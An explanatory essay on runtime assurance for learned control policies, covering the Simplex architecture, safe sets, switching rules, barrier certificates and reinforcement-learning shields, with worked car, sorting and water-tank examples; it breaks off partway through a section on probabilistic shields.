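# Runtime assurance for learned policies, and whether it can justify fast moral heuristics

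## What is runtime assurance, and why pair it with a learned policy?

Runtime assurance is a way of guaranteeing some property of a system while it runs. A trusted mechanism checks each action an untrusted component proposes and replaces it when necessary. Engineers use runtime assurance in aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles and robots, mostly where nobody can prove that the best-performing component is safe. That component may be a human pilot, a very complicated conventional program or, increasingly, a neural network that has learned its behaviour from data.

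Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has two programs for sorting lists. One is a bubble sort, which passes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is slow, but simple enough for a formal proof that it always sorts correctly. The other is fast but too complicated to prove anything about. Correct sorting is the critical property, and speed is only desirable.

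Sha puts the two programs in separate virtual machines so that faults in the fast sorter cannot spread. The fast sorter can access the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete them. When the sorter stops, the object goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. A timer runs throughout, set according to the fast sorter's expected speed. If the list is ready in time and in order, it becomes the output; otherwise, the bubble sort sorts the list.

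The check needs both halves, because a faulty program that could overwrite items might return a list of zeros for any input, and that list would be perfectly sorted. The arrangement is worthwhile because checking takes far less computation than sorting. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, a good fast sort about 20 million, and a bubble sort up to 500 billion. The result is provably correct whatever the fast sorter does, and Sha points out that a human could take the fast sorter's place. The bubble sort also guarantees a minimum level of performance, which the programmer can raise by replacing it with a faster verified program.

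The fast sorter is the *primary controller*, the high-performing but unverified component that normally acts. The order check and the timer form the *monitor*, and the bubble sort is the *fallback controller*, the simple, trusted component that takes over when the monitor triggers a switch. Runtime assurance that switches between two controllers in this way is called the *Simplex architecture*, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it using the same three parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, lists about half a dozen names used for each controller and distinguishes two kinds of fallback. A recovery controller handles an emergency and returns control as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller, like the bubble sort, finishes the task itself.

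### Why a learned policy resists verification

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In the simplest case, the system observes the whole *state*, the list of numbers that describes it at a given moment. For two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude, the state might be eight numbers, two for the position and two for the velocity of each aircraft. A learned policy comes from training, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions over many episodes and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward.

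A *specification* is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what must hold. Hobbs and colleagues give one for the two aircraft, which must never come within 30 metres of each other. With the leader at (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the condition is

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

This is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows at a definite moment.

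*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks whether the specification is the right one. Hobbs and colleagues phrase these checks as the questions "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" A program proven to sort dates in ascending order, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if its users wanted the newest first.

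An engineer can verify an ordinary program by showing that each of its branches preserves the required property. A neural network has no separate branch for a rule such as keeping 30 metres away. Its behaviour comes from many learned numbers acting together, so an engineer has to reason about all of them at once. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One translates the network and the required condition into a logical formula or an optimisation problem and passes it to a solver. The other searches the state space systematically, for instance on a grid, and uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change to rule out violations between the grid points.

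Both methods need far more computation as the problem grows. Many networks consist of units that either pass their input on or output zero. Three hundred such units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 10⁹⁰. A good solver can rule out most of them in groups, but the worst case is still infeasible. A grid with 100 points along each dimension needs 10¹⁶ points for the eight-number state above. A policy that works from camera images has thousands of inputs, and the solver has no condition to check because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learning-enabled pipelines as out of reach, and uses Simplex to cover what verification can't.

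Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a learned policy meets commercial aviation's safety standard. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident from testing alone that λ is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer needs about three billion hours without such a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand flying around the clock. Simulated hours cost less, but conclusions from them are only as reliable as the simulator. Retraining produces a new policy, which has to be tested from the beginning.

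Runtime assurance lets engineers establish safety by verifying the monitor and the fallback rather than the primary controller. Engineers design both without relying on how the primary works internally, so Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying safety gets no harder as the primary grows more complex and doesn't need repeating when the primary changes. This is the main reason to use runtime assurance with a policy that developers retrain every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues expect it to add confidence, but they still want some confidence in the primary itself.

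### From factory upgrades to neural controllers

Simplex was originally meant to address fear of upgrades and had nothing to do with machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe the design in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. It grew out of work on radar and feedback control in the early 1990s. In one of their anecdotes, a research department finds a better production process, but the plant never adopts it because the technician who wrote the control code has left, the last attempt to modify that code stopped the line, and the line manager does not want another attempt.

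The standard protection for critical systems at the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and act on the majority's output, but the copies share every design error. Voting also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox: if engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version brings the system down. Their solution was *analytic redundancy*, in which two components may behave quite differently as long as both meet the stated requirements. For example, an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks both keep passengers alive, although the masks are worse in every other respect.

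To illustrate the idea, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod standing upright on a moving cart. They invited spectators to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that the spectators' changes could improve the control but not degrade it, though this was a demonstration rather than a measured trial.

Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* turned the design into a general argument about where to spend effort. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, adapted from Sha's own, put the argument into a formula. The reliability of a component over a time t is

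R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is its complexity, E the effort spent on developing it and k a constant. Take a component that, with the whole budget behind it, fails on average once in ten years. Its chance of failing within one year is about 9.5%. Now split the same budget over three independently written versions that vote. Each version is worse, and the chance that at least two of them fail is about 16.7%. Split the budget instead between the original component and a backup one tenth as complex, and the chance that both fail drops to about 0.4%.

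The last figure assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch between them never fails. The formula is a postulate, chosen to express the beliefs that complexity causes bugs and that the last bugs are the hardest to remove, so the exact numbers are not reliable. Sha's argument depends only on their order. Diversity helps when it includes a simple component, but splitting a fixed budget among several complex ones can make the system less reliable.

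Complexity here means *logical* complexity, the number of cases someone has to go through to verify the component, rather than *computational* complexity, the number of steps the program takes to run. Bubble sort makes a good fallback because it has very few cases to verify, even though it takes many steps to run.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747, which Sha says had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha writes that while the normal controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

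The Boeing engineer Gregg Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes a looser arrangement. The flight computers drop from Normal mode into Secondary when enough equipment has failed, for instance after a total loss of air data. Secondary mode has no protections against leaving the normal flight envelope. In a third mode, Direct, the electronics that drive the control surfaces ignore the flight computers' commands. Equipment failure triggers the switch Bartley describes, whereas a Simplex monitor would respond to where the normal controller was taking the aircraft. The 777 is therefore good evidence that aircraft makers keep a plainer mode of control in reserve, but weaker evidence for the rest of the pattern.

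*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes how the architecture was first used to test new controllers and update them online, then for security, and later for deep learning and reinforcement learning. An important example is the Neural Simplex Architecture, which uses a neural network as the primary controller, backed by a verified baseline controller and a decision module (*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, 2026). The earlier objection to redundant copies applies just as strongly to neural networks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that traditional redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated design faults common in learned components, and that a backup using a different algorithm or kind of sensor shares fewer of them. Engineers have since used the pattern in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). A joint aviation standard for learned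 components, from SAE and EUROCAE, is still in development.

### Correct outputs and recoverable states

In the sorting system, the monitor can check whether the finished answer is right before anyone uses it. Sha places this in an older tradition of fault tolerance, the *recovery block*, which checks an output before releasing it. Controlling a physical system rarely allows such a check. Nobody can say whether three degrees of left rudder is the *correct* command at a given instant, because that depends on what comes next, and two good pilots might do different things.

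In Sha's approach, the monitor checks only whether the state after a command will still lie within the margin from which the fallback can stabilise the system. This is easier than determining whether the command is correct. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt".

Sha also illustrates this difference with a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after major surgery by pushing a button. Engineers can't verify the patient's behavior or build a monitor that measures whether the pain justifies another dose. But the pump can keep the total below a dangerous level by refusing any dose that comes too soon after the last one, which doesn't require judging whether the patient needs it.

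Checking only whether the system can recover is easier, but it guarantees less. The check allows commands that are clumsy, wasteful or pointless, as long as the fallback could still rescue the system afterwards. It also requires a prediction, whereas the sorting check only required looking at the list. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Tanya Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, supervised by Sha, gives the example of a toy car three metres from a wall and moving towards it at three metres per second. The car is safe at this instant, but it will hit the wall in one second. A monitor that checked only the present state would approve of the car until the crash. Control theory determines how early a Simplex controller must switch to the fallback.

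Even with a well-placed switch, Sha lists three things that engineers have to verify: that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs in time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. Crenshaw adds that Simplex "cannot guarantee absolute safety", because it protects only properties the system can monitor, and only against failures somebody anticipated. In the early pendulum demonstration, Simplex could not have stopped a faulty sensor from bringing the rod down.

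### When the pattern is not worth its cost

A monitor and a fallback add cost, more parts that can fail, more evidence to assemble for certification and, where security matters, more ways to attack the system. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, when ordinary simulation and testing give adequate confidence, or when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They also warn that it may be needlessly complicated for a system where neither safety nor the mission is at stake. Sha and colleagues had already made the safety controller optional for equipment that fails harmlessly. Runtime assurance becomes worth considering when failure would be serious, only a complex or neural controller can do the job, and no available analysis or test can certify that controller.

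Moral decisions can have the same structure. People settle many of them by *moral heuristics*, quick rules or learned responses that give a verdict without weighing every relevant consideration, and an AI system that has to act within seconds may have to do the same. Nobody can verify such a response for every case in which it will be used, and *deliberation*, the slow and explicit weighing of reasons and consequences, may finish too late. Could an AI system be justified in acting on a quick moral judgement if a trusted check can block the action, or switch to something safer, while the harm is still avoidable? The fast sorter can be used without being verified because "in order" has an exact meaning, checking the order takes little computation, and the bubble sort is always right. It is not obvious that morality has a counterpart to any of these.

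## How does a Simplex controller know when to switch?

A Simplex controller has to switch while the fallback can still prevent a violation. It should not switch much sooner, because the fallback is usually worse at the task. To find the right moment, engineers need a model of how the system moves and a set of states from which the fallback is certain to prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate both with a car driving straight at a wall.

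The car's state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. The controller sets the acceleration u, anywhere from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). It chooses u every tenth of a second and holds that value until the next choice. The example has no particular units.

### States that are already lost

The *constraint set* contains all the states that do not violate the safety property now. The car must not hit the wall, so its constraint set is every state with d ≥ 0. That includes the state in which the car is 0.77 units from the wall and moving at a speed of 1.4. The car needs 0.98 units to stop at full braking, so no command can prevent a collision from that state.

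The *safe set* leaves such states out. It contains only the states from which the property can still hold for all future time. A car that brakes at rate 1 from speed v stops after v seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/2 units. While the car is approaching the wall, it is therefore safe exactly when v² ≤ 2d. The quantity

h = 2d − v²

measures the margin, and the car is in the safe set as long as h is not negative. A car that is stationary or moving away is safe at any distance.

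This set is useful because it is *forward invariant*. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts inside the set and follows that controller never leaves it. Under full braking, 2d and v² shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant until the car stops.

Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller as well as the car. If the fallback could brake only half as hard, stopping would take v² units instead of v²/2, and many previously safe states would become unsafe. The *viability kernel* is the largest set that any permitted controller could keep invariant. Full braking protects the whole kernel for the car, but fallbacks for more complicated systems usually protect only part of it.

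### The induction argument

Before each decision, the monitor uses the model to predict the next state under the primary controller's proposed command. If that state is in the safe set, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts instead.

The proof that this works is by induction over decisions. Suppose the system is in the safe set now. If the monitor accepts the proposed command, the next state is in the safe set because the monitor has just checked that it is. If the monitor rejects the command, the next state is still in the safe set because the set is invariant under the fallback. So a system that starts in the safe set stays there, and the safe set contains no violations. The proof holds however the primary chooses its commands.

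A car starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall, and its primary controller always selects full acceleration. After t seconds its speed is t and its distance from the wall is 1.75 − t²/2.

| Time (s) | Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.030 | 1.2 | 0.720 |
| 1.3 | 0.905 | 1.3 | 0.845 |
| 1.4 | 0.770 | 1.4 | 0.980 |

At 1.2 s the monitor predicts the state at 1.3 s, calculates that the car could still stop from there, and allows the acceleration. At 1.3 s it predicts the state at 1.4 s, where stopping would take 0.98 units and only 0.77 remain, so it rejects the command and switches to the fallback controller, which brakes. The car stops at 2.6 s, 0.06 units from the wall. If the switch came one decision later, the car would hit the wall at a speed of about 0.65. With the half-strength fallback, the switch would have to come at 1.0 s.

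A simpler monitor activates the fallback when the current margin h falls to a small buffer ε or below, without predicting the next state. Hobbs and colleagues print this condition as h ≥ ε, which would activate the fallback far from danger and turn it off near the boundary. The condition should read h ≤ ε, because their own explanation has the fallback acting near the boundary.

The buffer has to cover the largest drop in h between two decisions. In the run above, h is 0.62 at 1.2 s, 0.12 at 1.3 s and −0.42 at 1.4 s. A controller with a buffer of 0.2 switches at 1.3 s, but one with a buffer of 0.1 doesn't switch until 1.4 s, which is too late.

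### Working out the safe set in advance or on the spot

The rule v² ≤ 2d defines an *explicit* safe set, one that engineers derive in advance as a formula. Evaluating the formula at run time takes very little computation, but for most systems the formula is hard to find. The available methods scale badly with the number of state variables, and the sets they produce can be much smaller than the true safe set. A monitor that uses a smaller set is still correct, but it interrupts the primary more often than necessary.

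The alternative is an *implicit* safe set, where the monitor simulates the fallback's path while the system runs. Engineers still need an invariant set, called the backup set, but it can be small and obvious, such as "stationary, or moving away from the wall". The monitor accepts a command if, after one step of that command, the simulated fallback reaches the backup set without a violation. At 1.3 s, the simulated car accelerates for another tenth of a second, brakes, and runs 0.21 units past the wall. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the real car starts braking immediately.

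The simulation has to run long enough for braking to finish. Braking from a speed of 1.3 takes thirteen steps, so a monitor that simulated only ten steps would reject every speed above 1, however far away the wall was. Checking the path only at separate points can also miss unsafe states between them. Engineers address this by using finer steps or by bounding how far the state can move from one point to the next.

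Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulating one recovery is usually feasible even when computing the whole safe set is not. Simulation is also easier to adapt when the surroundings change, they note, because the monitor needs only new simulation parameters, not a new set. But prediction errors grow with the length of the path. Designers can combine the methods, since a larger precomputed backup set allows a shorter simulation. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes the implicit approach by predicting the path of its recovery manoeuvre and comparing it with the terrain.

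### When to hand control back

An *unlatched* monitor returns control to the primary as soon as the activation condition stops holding, while a *latched* one keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

If the monitor for the car is unlatched, it checks the demand for full acceleration again at every decision. By 2.4 s the car has slowed to 0.2, and one more burst of acceleration would leave it just able to stop. The monitor allows the burst, then has to brake again a tenth of a second later. Switching like this is still safe, because the induction argument covers every decision, but it wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched monitor could keep braking until the car has stopped. Auto GCAS is latched and holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems don't return control until a human operator resets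 them.

### Changing the command instead of replacing it

A switch does nothing until the last possible decision and then brakes as hard as it can. *Active set invariance filtering* intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how fast the margin may shrink, with a stricter limit as the margin gets smaller.

For the car, h changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u). That is zero under full braking and −4v under full acceleration. The filter requires

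−2v(1 + u) + kh ≥ 0,

where k is a decay rate that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, and doesn't let it fall at all once it reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the primary asked for. With a single number to control, this amounts to a cap on the acceleration:

u ≤ kh/(2v) − 1.

After one second, the unfiltered car is at distance 1.25 with speed 1.0, and its margin is 1.5. With k = 1, the cap is 1.5/2 − 1 = −0.25, so the car has to brake gently. The switch would still permit full acceleration here and for another two decisions. With k = 4, the cap is 2, which is no restriction, so the designer can choose a larger k to make the filter intervene later but less smoothly. If the filter with k = 1 runs from the start, it begins to reduce the acceleration after about 0.66 s.

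The guarantee requires that some permitted command always satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking always does, because braking makes the first term zero and kh is never negative inside the safe set. In general, finding an h for which such a command always exists is as hard as finding an explicit safe set. Once engineers have that h, this version of the filter doesn't in principle need a separate fallback, although Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one in case the optimiser fails to find a command.

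The condition must also hold at every instant, but a digital controller keeps each command fixed until its next update. A filter that checks the condition ten times a second therefore needs some extra margin.

### Returning to a retrained policy

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch. This is a serious drawback, because one bad command permanently removes a policy that is otherwise better. Their architecture retrains the policy while the fallback is in control, then hands control back.

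During this time the policy runs in shadow mode, where it still proposes commands but the system only simulates one step of each. The policy receives a large penalty for a command from which the fallback could not recover, and a reward for performance otherwise. It regains control when it would not trigger another switch for some number of steps in simulation, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Neither the retraining nor the return of control needs verification, because the monitor still checks every command.

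Phan and colleagues tested the penalty on an inverted pendulum, training policies with two standard learning algorithms for a million time steps each. In one version, whenever the policy proposed an unrecoverable command, the fallback's command replaced it in both the simulation and the training data. In the other, the policy's own command went into the training data with a penalty. They then ran the policies from 1,000 random starting states. The policies trained on the fallback's corrections produced an unrecoverable command in every run, and the penalised policies never did. This is probably because nothing in the first group's training data marked their own proposals as bad. A pendulum is a small problem, but the result shows that a policy can perform well behind a monitor during training without learning to be safe.

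The main case studies were a rover crossing a field of obstacles and a controller for an artificial pancreas. The rover's fallback resembles the car's. It brakes as hard as possible, and is certain to succeed when the braking distance v²/(2a) is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, where v is the rover's speed and a is its maximum deceleration.

### Doing without a verified fallback

For systems with complicated dynamics, proving that a fallback always works may be as hard as proving the same of the primary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by having the monitor verify individual plans instead of the fallback that produces them.

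At each step, the primary proposes one command, and the fallback proposes a sequence that begins with that command. The monitor checks whether the sequence is *permanently safe*, meaning that the property holds while the system carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. If so, the monitor stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it discards the sequence and carries out the next command from the one it stored earlier.

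For the car at 1.2 s, the sequence might be one step of full acceleration, thirteen steps of full braking, and then zero acceleration. The simulated car stops 0.06 units from the wall, so the monitor stores the plan. At 1.3 s, every plan that begins with another step of full acceleration hits the wall, so the monitor rejects whatever the fallback proposes and starts the thirteen stored braking steps. It would also start them if the fallback's program had crashed or had sent nothing in time.

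The safety proof is again an induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a monitor could reject everything and follow its first plan forever. They therefore prove a second theorem, about *transparency*. The primary's command is always carried out if the primary proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever there is one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. The safety theorem needs much weaker conditions, so a poor fallback can reduce performance but doesn't make the system unsafe.

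In their first case study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots that started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting short the optimisation that produces their commands. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7.

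The second case study simulates groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback is a set of neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system covers encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and so changed their planned routes much less. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

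These results show that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system if the simulation is accurate and fast enough. Speed may be a problem for the largest group. The code simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, and the system makes a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. Running out of time would not cause a collision, because the monitor would continue with the stored plan, but the primary would lose control more often. A later version, *The black-box simplex architecture for runtime assurance of multi-agent CPS* (2025), makes interventions less disruptive by blending the two controllers' commands instead of switching completely.

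### A switching rule from a barrier certificate

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) keeps the verified fallback and derives the switching rule from the fallback's safety proof. The proof is a *barrier certificate*, a function of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot drop below zero while the fallback is in control. The car's margin h serves as the barrier certificate as the car approaches the wall.

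To predict the certificate's value one control period ahead, the monitor uses a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the present value and its rates of change. For the car at 1.3 s under full acceleration, h is 0.12, its first derivative is −5.2 and its second is −4. Over a tenth of a second this gives

0.12 − 0.52 − 0.02 = −0.42,

which is exactly the value at 1.4 s. For most systems the expansion is only approximate, so the monitor subtracts the largest possible error and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state could leave the region for which the error bound holds. Evaluating a polynomial takes far less computation than working out every state the system might reach, which an earlier barrier-based design did at each decision.

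Damare and colleagues applied this to a simulated *microgrid*, a small power network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural controller regulated the voltage of a solar installation, which had to stay within 3% of its target, and a conventional voltage controller served as the fallback. To measure how early the rule switches, they used a dummy primary controller that pushed the voltage up until it broke the limit. Over 100 runs, the switch came after 127.4 control periods on average and the violation would have come after 130.2, a difference of about nine milliseconds.

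The neural controller was also worth keeping, since in the simplest configuration it brought the voltage to its target in an average of 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. It never triggered a switch in the ordinary test runs of that configuration. Damare and colleagues then searched for states that would make it fail. Starting from 100,000 states in each of three configurations, they found eight, six and five such states. All of them led to violations when the neural controller ran alone, but none did with Simplex.

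They also tested retraining in the style of Neural Simplex. The retrained policies still failed from some of the adversarial states when the fallback handed control back early, but from none of them when it kept control a little longer. These were the same states that had triggered the retraining, so the test doesn't show how the policies would respond to a new attack.

The safety proof applies to a model of the microgrid that leaves out the dynamics of the transmission lines. The model's voltages differed from the detailed simulator's by at most 0.21%, but the 2022 proof doesn't account for this difference. The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), accounts for such errors as long as engineers can bound them, and its controller still switches only a few control periods before a violation.

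### What every proof assumes

All these proofs require a written safety property, such as d ≥ 0, and a system that starts in the safe set or with a safe plan. They also assume that the monitor works correctly and receives the correct state, the model is adequate, everything runs on time, the primary's faults cannot spread, and the fallback can keep the system safe. The car stops only 0.06 units from the wall, so a small error in any of these can cause a crash.

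Suppose a sensor overstates the distance by 0.25 units. At 1.3 s the monitor predicts a distance of 1.02 instead of 0.77, calculates that the car could still stop, and allows another step of acceleration. The car then hits the wall even though the monitor worked as designed. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the full state, and note that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. Auto GCAS has separate checks for bad inputs because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

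The model can be wrong in the same way. If the real brakes deliver only 0.9 instead of 1, stopping from a speed of 1.3 takes 0.94 units, but the car has only 0.905 left. Engineers can allow for this by requiring safety under every error within a stated range, though the guarantee doesn't cover errors outside it. If the brakes may deliver anything from 0.9 to 1, the safe set shrinks to v² ≤ 1.8d and the switch moves earlier, to 1.2 s. For more complicated systems, the monitor computes the set of all states the system might reach and checks that none is a violation. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about two milliseconds.

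A correct decision can arrive too late. If the brake command takes effect one period late, it leads to the same crash at 0.65 as a late switch. Time limits on the primary and on the monitor's calculations handle programs that hang, as long as a safe command is ready when the limit expires.

Sha also requires protection from the primary's faults, which is mostly ordinary computer engineering. The induction argument holds whatever command the primary proposes, but only if the primary cannot overwrite the monitor's memory, use up the processor's time or crash an operating system it shares with the fallback. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on dedicated hardware.

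Finally, the fallback has to work when the monitor switches to it. Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the program that proposes the plans, but the brakes still have to carry them out. A fallback can also preserve one safety property while violating another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. If a separate fallback handles each danger and the system deals with the most critical one first, the aircraft may avoid the ground by leaving its permitted airspace.

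## How is a shield computed, and what can it promise when outcomes are uncertain?

In most of the Simplex designs, engineers work out the safe set themselves and supply a fallback. A *shield* is a monitor that a computer derives from a formal specification and a model of the world. The same calculation also produces safe actions to replace unsafe ones, so engineers don't have to design a separate fallback. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea from conventional control software to learned policies.

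The running example is a hot-water tank. A policy learns to open and close the inlet valve to minimize the heater's energy use. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open.

### Solving a game backwards

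The specification is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as G, "always", and X, "at the next step", to ordinary logic. G(level > 0) means that the tank never runs dry. With one step per second, the three-second rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Software translates these formulas into an *automaton*, a diagram with finitely many states that tracks the part of the past the rules depend on, which for the valve is how recently it moved. Any violation leads to an error state, so a rule about the past can be checked from the current state alone.

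The model lists what could happen next after each action, without probabilities. It can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real tank can do. It can also leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, such as the relation between water level and energy use, which the policy has to learn.

The automaton and the model together define a game between the controller and its environment. At each step, the environment can produce any observation the model permits, and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the error state never occurs. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that a winning strategy works for every sequence of observations the model permits.

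A computer solves the game backwards from the bad states. It starts with all the other states and removes any state where no action is certain to lead to a remaining one. Each removal can make further states unsafe, so it repeats this until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which is the safe set for this model.

Take a robot in a world with four states, A, B, C and a pit.

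| State | Action | Possible next states | Does the shield allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | stay | A | yes |
| A | go on | B | yes |
| B | go back | A | yes |
| B | go on | C | no |
| C | wait | C or the pit | no |
| C | go back | B or the pit | no |

The first pass removes C, because both of its actions may lead to the pit. The second pass removes nothing, since the robot can go back from B to A and stay there. The winning region is therefore A and B, and the shield blocks the step from B to C. The robot would violate nothing by standing in C, but it could no longer be sure of avoiding the pit. If the robot could not go back from B, the second pass would remove B as well, and the shield would block the earlier step from A to B.

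The game for the water tank has 602 states, and solving it gives two limits that aren't in the specification. The shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and up to 6 litres could flow in while none flowed out. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

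### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* replaces the policy's chosen action if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues compute both from the same winning region.

A pre-shield requires a policy that can accept a changing list of options. A post-shield works with any finished policy, but the basic version replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be a poor choice. The policy can instead rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Like a Simplex monitor, a post-shield has to stay in place after training.

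### What a classical shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first is safety, which means the system never violates the specification, whatever the policy proposes. The proof uses the same induction as the one for Simplex, because every allowed action leads to a state that has another allowed action.

The other property is maximal *permissiveness*, which means that the shield allows as much acceptable behaviour as any safe shield could. The proof is that for every blocked action there is a possible world, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which the action creates some chance of a violation that no later behaviour can remove. A shield that allowed the action would be unsafe in that world.

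Both guarantees depend on the model. If the real tank always loses at least half a litre a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the model allows the outflow to be zero. If the tank springs a leak that the model rules out, the shield guarantees nothing. The controller wins the game if this happens, because it only has to succeed in worlds that fit the model.

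### Allowing a little risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could eventually make a violation unavoidable, however small the probability. On a slippery floor, this might rule out nearly every action. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no classical shield exists. The alternative is to limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous taxi whose chance of a collision must stay below 0.5%.

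This needs a model with probabilities. The usual choice is a *Markov decision process*, in which each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. For every action, a program called a model checker calculates the probability of disaster if the policy takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible. Call this the action's risk. The *δ-shield* of Jansen and colleagues allows an action if

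δ × (its risk) ≤ (the risk of the safest available action).

The shield always allows at least one action. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions; with δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one; and with δ = 0, it allows every action.

The shield makes this comparison separately at each state, so the risks it allows can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works like a journey in three stages. The first two stages each offer a safe road and a shortcut with a 10% chance of disaster. The last stage carries a 10% risk whatever the traveller does. If the limit for the whole journey is 20%, the traveller can take one shortcut, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but not both, which would raise the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

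At the first stage, the shortcut has a risk of 19% and the safe road has a risk of 10%. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut, because half of 19% is less than 10%. A traveller who survives the first stage faces the same risks at the second, so the shield allows the second shortcut too, and the policy exceeds the limit.

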